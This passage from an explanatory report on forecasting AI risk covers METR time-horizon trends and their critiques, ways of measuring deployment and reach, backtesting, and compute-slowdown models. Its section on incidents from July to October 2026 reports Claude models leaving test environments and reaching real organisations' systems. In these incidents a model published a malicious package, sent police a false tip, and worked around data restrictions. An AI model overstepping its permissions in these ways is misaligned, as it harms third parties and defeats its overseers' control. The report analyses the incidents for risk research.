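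Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is happening. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models do the work that their own employees assign. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR's trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, the trend implies 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

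Part of the gap may come from how each side measures time. If OpenAI bases task times on an employee who knows the code, and METR on a contractor who doesn't, that alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would shrink the gap from 33 to between 2 and 7. Naam also estimated these models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using measured horizons.

Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the work employees assign may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. METR avoids this problem by keeping tasks that people have finished or that its staff judge feasible.

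These points weaken Naam's argument about the level of the horizon more than the argument about its growth. A fixed difference in timing would not make OpenAI's internal horizon grow more slowly. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a slower trend, but this kind of evidence could overturn METR's reply about messy work, and OpenAI can extend the series by continuing to publish.

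### Training on similar work

A computer can mark METR's software tasks, so the objection that benchmarks mostly contain the kinds of task companies train for applies to them too. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is hard to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

Kwa and colleagues can answer part of this. Models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times on repairs from METR's own code, which were not in their training data, so the companies had not simply trained on the answers. But a computer can check code repairs too, so this doesn't answer the wider objection. The weak results on judgment tasks in November are what we would expect if that objection were right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of fast AI timelines, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised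 that models fell short on them.

### Is length a good measure of difficulty?

In the original data, the time a task takes people explained about 80% of the differences in how often models succeeded, even though some tasks take a long time because they are tedious and others are quick only for someone with rare knowledge. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives the reason that models seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any single step.

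METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that the assumption holds over most of the range but fails between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were all about equally hard for models, so a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures.

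The correction matters little for today's models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes. It matters more for projection, because nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the tasks METR has timed. If tasks of one to six months are about equally hard for models, the horizon could jump from one month to six with little real progress. If difficulty rises more steeply with task length, growth in the horizon would appear to stall.

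*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has an even scale like temperature's. A degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody can say whether going from a one-hour horizon to two hours is as large an improvement as going from 20 hours to 40. On this view, a straight line on METR's graph doesn't show that capability is growing exponentially. A forecaster can still use the line to predict the horizon if the danger in question depends on the length of tasks rather than on general capability.

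Task length is also less useful outside software, and a time horizon would not mean much for tasks where human time is a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found this weak relationship for understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Few long tasks, and a trend sturdier than its points

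*Time Horizon 1.1* includes 31 tasks that take humans 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Across all tasks, 29% had experts' estimates instead of measured times. The newest horizon estimates depend most on the long tasks, whose timings are the least reliable.

A blogger tested how much this matters in November 2026. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it comes from one or two people or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable:

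- Allowing for uncertain human times widened their ranges by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the successful attempts and so tends to make tasks look shorter than they are.
- A consistent error in the timings, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If the true length of every task is *c* times METR's figure, then every model's true horizon is also *c* times METR's estimate. On a logarithmic scale, this error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues likewise wrote that they trusted the slope more than any one model's horizon.

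The slope changes only if the error depends on task length. If a task with measured length t has a true length of c × t^γ, then a measured horizon h corresponds to a true horizon of c × h^γ, and the logarithm of the true horizon grows γ times as fast. For example, if γ is 1.2, a measured doubling time of 110 days corresponds to a true doubling time of about 92 days. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

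The reanalysis covers errors in the human timings but not the choice of tasks or starting year, both of which have already moved the doubling time by more than 10%. A forecaster can rely on the horizon having grown exponentially, and can be fairly confident of a doubling time between three and five months in recent years. Claims that a given model has reached a 40-hour horizon deserve much less confidence. METR also doesn't measure every model, so its record can miss a leading one. By May 2026, it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

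### Long projects and short expert steps

The horizon is most useful for dangers that require a model to carry out a long project by itself, and losing control of AI research is the clearest case. If a model can do only an hour's work at a time, a person has to plan each step and check the result, which gives them many chances to notice something wrong. A model that can do a month's work needs far fewer checks. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol concentrated on capability because METR thinks limited capability does more than good behaviour to prevent a catastrophic loss of control with current models. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

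Only some hacking requires long projects. Taking over a company's network can require a long series of steps, each depending on the last, but finding one flaw in a program may be a short job for a specialist. An attacker can also have a model try many different targets, which is more promising than repeating a task the model has already failed, because its attempts at the same task often end the same way. A single task horizon covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity can't show which kind of attack has become possible.

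The task horizon is a poor guide to how much a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The beginner does the lab work and may need the model only to explain why a step failed, which an expert could do in minutes. The value of that help depends on whether the explanation is right. A model could become much better at this without any increase in its horizon on software tasks, or its horizon could rise from 10 hours to 40 without its advice improving. The horizon would become relevant if a model could plan and direct the whole project, and Kwa and colleagues list the autonomous development of such weapons among the things that sufficiently capable AI could do.

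To project job losses, a forecaster would need the horizon at 80% success or higher on the messy tasks that employers assign. OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes is closer to that measure than METR's figure of a working week, even if some of the difference comes from how the two organizations time their tasks.

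## How widely a model is deployed

The risk from a model could rise when ten times as many people start using it, or when a company connects it to the company's bank account, but neither changes the model's parameter count, training compute, benchmark scores or task horizon.

### Why exposure matters

Harms too rare to notice in one conversation add up over many. Suppose one answer in ten million leads to a serious injury (an invented figure). A model that gives a million answers a week would cause about one injury every ten weeks. The same model would cause 1,000 a week if it gave ten billion answers. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, describe a slower version of this, in which a chatbot's slight influence on what each user knows and believes can shift public opinion when it has millions of users.

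Systems that use the same model share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each rely on a model that has a 1% chance of failing badly each year. If they use 1,000 different models that fail independently, about ten companies have a failure in a typical year, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all use the same model, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 fail together in about one year out of 100 and none fail in the others. Multiplying the number of users by the average harm gives the same answer in both cases, so a forecaster also has to know how many users depend on the same model.

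On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using its model, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. Fable 5 had come out that month, so few customers can have built much on it, and losing a model that companies had used for years would do more damage.

That kind of dependence is growing. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, and they described few layoffs but less hiring. A company that makes these changes may end up with too few people to do the work if the model fails.

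### Four meanings of deployment

"Deployment" can refer to at least four quantities:

- *Users*: how many people or organisations use a model in a given period.
- *Volume*: how much they use it, for example in requests or hours.
- *Permissions*: what the model can reach and do, such as opening websites, running code or sending email.
- *Copies*: how many instances of the model run at once.

These aspects of deployment can change very differently, as they did at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees were working with ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Agent hours had grown much faster than the number of users inside the company, which can grow only as fast as the company hires. Meanwhile, Anthropic was cutting some permissions. According to its *Improving our alignment and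 security efforts* (2026), a security drive that began in April reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that contain its models. The company also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

More copies do not mean proportionally more work, either. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites the same workforce study's finding that an agent sits idle for 80% of an interactive session, waiting for a person to answer. If the six hours include this idle time, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for each hour an employee worked.

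Volume can also rise without new users. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw under its subscriptions and began charging for that use separately. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes a conflict between heavy users, who want agents running constantly, and AI companies, which are trying to control costs and capacity.

### How the EU study would measure reach

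Röttger and colleagues, outside experts who wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, define *reach* as the number of people who interact directly with a given model by sending it something that it responds to. Reading an AI-written article doesn't count. If it did, every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

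They propose that whoever offers a model to the public or to employees should report three numbers each month:

- registered users who sent the model more than *N* requests
- for services without registration, the number of internet addresses that did so
- customers who did so through an *API*, a connection that lets other software use the model

*N* would be more than 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. An API customer may run an app with a million users, so the customer would report those users separately. An EU authority would then add up the figures for each model.

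Röttger and colleagues expect that only companies with thousands of users, perhaps hundreds of companies, would have to report. The number of users might become a reason for stricter rules once a model has millions of them, far above the 10,000 business users at which the EU's AI Act already presumes a high impact on the market.

They reject two easier methods. Downloads, web searches and news coverage indicate a model's popularity but not how many people used it last month, and some of these figures are easy to inflate. Surveys fail because people know they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model and version they are using.

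The harms they consider are political bias, prejudice about groups such as women or ethnic minorities, the spread of one country's culture at the expense of others, and misinformation. They leave out the effect on jobs, which comes from AI in general and not from one model, and the use of models in critical settings such as hospitals and the financial system. The second omission matters for risk projection because a model that helps run a power grid could do great damage with a few dozen users.

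### Current figures

OpenAI has published some of the largest user numbers. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg, gave OpenAI's latest figures for ChatGPT as over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February.

People have already made wrong forecasts by extending this curve. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). If that number had quadrupled again over the next 14 months, it would have reached 3.2 billion by December 2026, more than two and a half times the real figure. OpenAI aimed for a billion by the end of 2025 and got there seven months late. Growth then picked up again, with 200 million users added in two months, according to ClawBeat's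 *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with a ChatGPT product lead. But about one person in seven already uses ChatGPT every week, so the number cannot double three more times.

The number of copies and the volume of use have no such ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of ChatGPT users has grown 1.5-fold since October 2025. On volume, ClawBeat reports that ChatGPT users make 1.5 billion images a week and run about a fifth as many searches as Google's users do.

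All the ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI. Independent data are scarcer, though Epoch AI's finding that near-daily AI use has more than doubled suggests that more people are using AI and that they are using it more often. None of these figures measures reach as the EU study defines it. ChatGPT runs several models, and OpenAI's total covers the whole world.

### Few users, or none that anyone can count

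A model that only its developer's staff can use has almost no reach, but internal use is where a company could lose control of AI research. Human attention is now the main limit on agents at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If that output doubled again, reading it would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The share of agents' work that a person checks would be more useful for projecting loss of control than any count of users.

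Anthropic also found that its internal use of agents had outgrown the usual access controls and monitoring, a problem nobody could have detected from public usage figures. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Who uses a model can matter more than how many users it has. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the US government threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that one foreign organisation had access to its Mythos model. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn the access without needing a threat.

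Even the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many people use it, because nobody records its use on private computers. Röttger and colleagues would count people who use an open-weight model through a hosting company, but not individuals who run one themselves, because there are too few of them to affect a total in the millions. That is reasonable for bias, but it leaves out the people who matter most for hacking, since a criminal with a copy of GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that broke into Firefox, has good reason to run it privately.

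### Incidents during testing, July to October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations, three in all. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs.

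In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

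A forecast based on public users could not have anticipated this, because the public was not involved. A forecast based on the number of copies would not have helped either, since each run used a single copy working alone. The number of runs did matter, because this happened in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Only a company that runs such tests many thousands of times would expect to see something so rare.

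Permissions probably mattered most. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test on Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of its 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate, 21%, is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. The comparison is rough, because the tests and models differed and many of Anthropic's runs may never have had internet access. But a gap that wide is much more likely to come from a difference in access than from a difference in how many people use Claude.

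In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted forms it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

One of these cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places in the company's small, fast class of models. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports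 that the website marked the tip as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal tests. Removing this access lowers the risk without changing the models or the number of people who use them.

The models' behaviour was also at fault. In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared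 with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A forecaster could not have inferred that difference from any measure of deployment.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This doesn't show that public use is safe, because Anthropic describes the records as coming from tests, training and similar work, not from customers' conversations. It does have reason to expect less trouble among customers, since most of them never tell Claude to attack anything, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

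### Harms that grow with the number of users

The number of users may well be a better guide to the risk from bias than capability is. Röttger and colleagues argue that any reasonably capable model can be biased, so a mediocre model with a hundred million users can distort public debate more than a frontier model with a thousand. They think wide deployment alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but is almost certainly causing harm already.

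The total effect of a model's bias depends on the size of the bias as well as the number of users, and a developer can change the model's behaviour for every user in a single update. If the number of users grows 1.5-fold in a year and an update halves the bias, the total effect falls by a quarter. A forecaster therefore also has to measure the bias in a sample of answers, and measure it again whenever the model changes.

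How well reach measures the risk of manipulation depends on who is doing the manipulating. If a chatbot itself nudges people towards a political view, the people at risk are its users, so reach measures how many there are. If a campaign uses a model to write thousands of fake posts, the people at risk are the readers, whom the EU study excludes, and the campaign may count as one user. The volume of text and how persuasive it is would then be better variables to track.

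Emotional dependence, which the study does not list among its harms, doesn't require much capability. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a program that did little more than turn their sentences back into questions. But the number of users is a crude measure of this harm too, because somebody who asks for a few recipes a month counts the same as somebody who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. The closest public figure is ClawBeat's 250 million weekly users of ChatGPT's voice mode, but that includes people who only dictate text and doesn't show how long people talk. OpenAI could publish how many people spend more than, say, two hours a day in conversation, which would be a far better number to extrapolate.

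Job losses also seem to depend more on how much each worker uses AI than on how many workers use it. Dominguez reports that as agent hours grew at Anthropic, the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. This is a single, unusual company, and its hiring may have changed for other reasons. But once everyone at a company uses AI, the number of users there stops rising, while the amount of work AI takes over can keep growing.

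## Testing a variable on past data and checking that it still holds

Before relying on a variable, a forecaster can check how well it would have predicted things that have already happened. This is a *backtest*. It has five steps:

1. *Fix the target.* Write down exactly what to predict, such as the best score on a named version of a benchmark on a given date.
2. *Fit on old data.* Choose a cutoff date and use nothing from after it.
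3. *Predict the later data* and measure the error.
4. *Compare candidates* on the same target and dates, including a very simple one such as the calendar date.
5. *Keep checking* after publishing the forecast, because a relation that held up to the cutoff can still break.

The usual measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (predicted − actual)²)

If a forecaster predicts scores of 60% and 70% and the actual scores are 55% and 80%, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √((25 + 100) ÷ 2), or about 8 points. Squaring the errors gives large misses disproportionate weight.

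Backtests in this field nearly always test whether a variable predicts capability, because there are years of benchmark scores but no series of AI catastrophes. A good result is evidence that the variable predicts what models can do, but that alone isn't enough to predict harm.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict the benchmark scores of the best models. Two predict the score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four use one of those inputs to predict a model's general ability, then convert that into a score. They measure general ability with either *PC-1*, the weighted mix of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ, or *Elo*, a rating from a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

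They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The average errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
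| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best routes start from the release date, even though a date doesn't cause anything. In a separate test on all 38 models, the date predicted scores worse than compute did (errors of 14.6 points against 10.2), presumably because companies also keep releasing small, weak models. At the frontier, the date probably stands in for everything that improves together, including compute and algorithms. A forecast based on the date would therefore fail as soon as those stopped improving at their usual pace. For example, it would keep rising even if every company paused training for a year.

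The differences between the best routes are small and the data are limited, with some test periods lasting only two months. With six candidates and so few frontier models, the top route may have ranked first partly by luck. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, from date through Elo, for their real forecasts because nearly all frontier models have an Elo rating and few have a published compute figure.

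They made these forecasts for January 2026, about a year ahead:

| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best available setup | Date for a high score, best available data | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

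The forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out well. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored 80.8%, six points below the forecast for the best setup. That error was smaller than the route's average error in the backtest. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, a month after scores were forecast to reach 90%.

The RE-Bench forecast probably underestimated the pace of progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four RE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, succeeded in 0% to 50%. These pass rates aren't on the same scale as the forecast of 0.73, but Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might err in this direction because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning training.

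### Eight curves through the same points

A forecaster who has chosen a variable still has to choose the shape of its curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight shapes, from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. Epoch AI fitted each shape to four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted the curves to early data, predicted all the later data, then added one data point and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their prediction errors over six months.

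On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to split the data this way, because reasoning models had not yet arrived. Several curves that bend steadily upwards fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

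Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can diverge widely over several years. Suppose one forecaster assumes that the horizon will double three times a year indefinitely, while another assumes that it starts at that pace but that the pace rises by 50% a year. After six months, their predictions differ by about 12%, far less than the uncertainty in any single horizon estimate. After three years, they differ by a factor of about 380. A six-month backtest therefore can't establish which forecast is more reliable for 2029.

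The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so someone projecting how well models can advise on making a virus should not assume the faster growth rate applies.

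### One projection worked in full

Suppose we want to know when a model will have a 50% horizon of one working month, which is about 167 hours if a working year is 2,000 hours. We start from 16 hours in March 2026, about the longest horizon that METR's tasks could measure reliably that spring.

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 16) = log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4

- At one doubling every 7 months: 3.4 × 7 ≈ 24 months, or March 2028
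- At one doubling every 3.6 months: 3.4 × 3.6 ≈ 12 months, or March 2027

The starting point is uncertain too. METR tried several reasonable ways of calculating the horizon of Opus 4.6, which its usual method puts at 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up gives 7 hours and 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improves the model's record. This happens because the few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed the 50% point further out.

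A starting point 40% lower adds about 0.7 doublings, which take 5 months at the slow rate and under 3 at the fast one, so the growth rate matters more in this example. Requiring 80% reliability matters about as much as the growth rate, because it adds 2.3 doublings, which would take between 8 and 16 months.

We can already check the projection once. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September 2026, has a horizon of about 40 hours. Projecting six months from March gives 29 hours at the slow rate and 51 at the fast one. The measured figure is almost exactly in the middle, so it doesn't favour either rate, and METR had also switched to longer tasks in the meantime. Starting again from 40 hours in September leaves 2.1 doublings, which would take until spring 2027 at the fast rate and late 2027 at the slow one. This narrows the gap between the two dates from 12 months to about 7.

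### If compute growth slows

Both rates assume that whatever drives the growth will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if companies could no longer increase their compute as fast. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. In the long run this gives:

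growth rate of horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

- *s* is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute.
- *λ* is how strongly research responds to more compute for experiments.
- *β* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

All three are constants, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. In the worked example, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the fast projection would become the same as the slow one.

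Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's spending forecast from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the period of slower growth.

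The model assumes that horizons and compute both grow at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025. Horizons have since grown faster, while Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. The model projects a two-year delay in reaching a one-week horizon, but that horizon arrived in 2026. The date of 2033 therefore relies on an outdated growth rate. The claim about a slowdown could still be right, because the slowdown hasn't happened.

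It also assumes that compute limits research and labour does not, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of research without compute running short, which contradicts the strictest version of the assumption. Davidson adds that compute could become the limit later, especially if the best new algorithms work only in larger training runs.

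This evidence comes from one company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers to the model. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year (an invented figure), the cut would be only about 30% under the same formula.

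Some evidence supports the claim that *s* is constant. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open-weight models, one shared slope explains about 91% of the variation in horizon, though the line levels off for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

The labour objection therefore implies a shorter delay, and the levelling-off objection implies a longer one. The model is more useful for conditional forecasts than for the dates it gives. If compute growth halves and horizon growth falls by 30% to 50%, the fast projection would lengthen from 12 months to between 17 and 24 months.

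### A wrong rate or a wrong variable

A forecast can miss because the variable grew faster than expected or because it was the wrong variable to follow. Cotra's January forecast shows the difference. It gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. In February, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours.

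By late November the record was about 40 hours. January's median was too low by 0.7 doublings. With a month to go, February's guess is too high by at least 1.3 doublings. Cotra had noted that the measurement of Opus 4.6 was noisy, but still raised the forecast too far in response to it. The new tasks may also give lower figures than the old ones would have.

These were mistakes about the growth rate. Time horizons kept growing exponentially, so a forecaster could correct the error by refitting the trend line. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that they now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months also implies tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

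A wrong variable is a worse problem, because even a perfect forecast of it would not predict the danger. In the notation used earlier, where harm *H* depends on the variable *V* with an exponent *a*, the error has two parts:

error in log H = a × (error in log V) + error in the link

When a forecast misses, putting the variable's actual value into the old formula shows whether the formula was wrong or only the variable's projected growth. For example, a forecaster might expect a horizon of 24 hours and 24 units of harm, with harm rising in proportion to the horizon. If the horizon turns out to be 40 hours and harm is 40 units, only the growth rate was wrong. If harm is still 24 units, or is 100, the assumed link between horizon and harm was wrong too.

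Cotra gives a reason to expect the link between the horizon and real work to weaken. Teams routinely divide month-long projects among several people, which isn't useful for an hour of debugging. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might make progress on a project of any length. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in skill. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. Cotra doubts that dividing the work would fully succeed, since splitting a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

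Waiting for a one-year time horizon before acting on the risk that a company loses control of its AI research could be a serious mistake. The company might give a year-long project to many copies of a model that can each handle week-long tasks.

### Signs that the link has broken

Errors that keep growing on one side are a warning, and their pattern helps to identify the cause. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of *d* months and the true one is *D*, the error after *t* months is t ÷ D − t ÷ d doublings. Assuming 7 months when the truth is 3.6 gives:

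| Months since the forecast | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in doublings | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Real value ÷ predicted value | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 |

An error that grows steadily suggests that the forecast used the wrong rate. An error that appears suddenly and then stays the same size suggests a one-off jump or a change in the test. If errors remain when the forecaster uses the variable's actual values, the link between the variable and the outcome it is used to predict is failing.

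Some runs of errors in the same direction are just luck. An unbiased forecaster has a 1-in-8 chance of missing in the same direction four times in a row, and a 1-in-32 chance of doing so six times in a row. The same unexpected events affect forecasts for overlapping periods, so ten of them may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

Another warning sign is when two measures stop moving together. This happened with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki had suggested using to set limits on development. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December about the company's figures for *perplexity*, the same measure on a different scale. Perplexity has departed from its trend, while Epoch AI's capability index and a similar index called the MCI have stayed on theirs.

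One explanation, which METR calls a hypothesis, is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Benchmark scores depend on this skill, but perplexity doesn't measure it. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone settles the question, a limit based on loss and one based on an index could take effect at quite different times.

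Forecasters can check whether two measures still track each other by converting one into the other. In spring 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* used the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's capability-index score to estimate its time horizon. The estimate was 87 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6, or 2.86 doublings. METR's tasks were too short to check this. In November, METR used new tasks and measured about 40 hours for newer models, less than half the estimate. Either the index and the horizon no longer match as they used to, or the old and new tasks measure different things.

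### When the test itself changes

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows how hard it is to tell those two explanations apart. Costa collected the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, intending to relate compute to capability, and found that the data hardly overlapped:

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 |
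| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate, so outsiders can't directly test whether compute still predicts the horizon of the newest frontier models. They also can't assume that the missing figures resemble the known ones, because companies choose what to disclose. Costa selected the sample by hand, so the shares describe only these 62 systems.

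Costa also compared the two versions of METR's test, using the seven models that had results on both:

log₂(new horizon) = α + b × log₂(old horizon)

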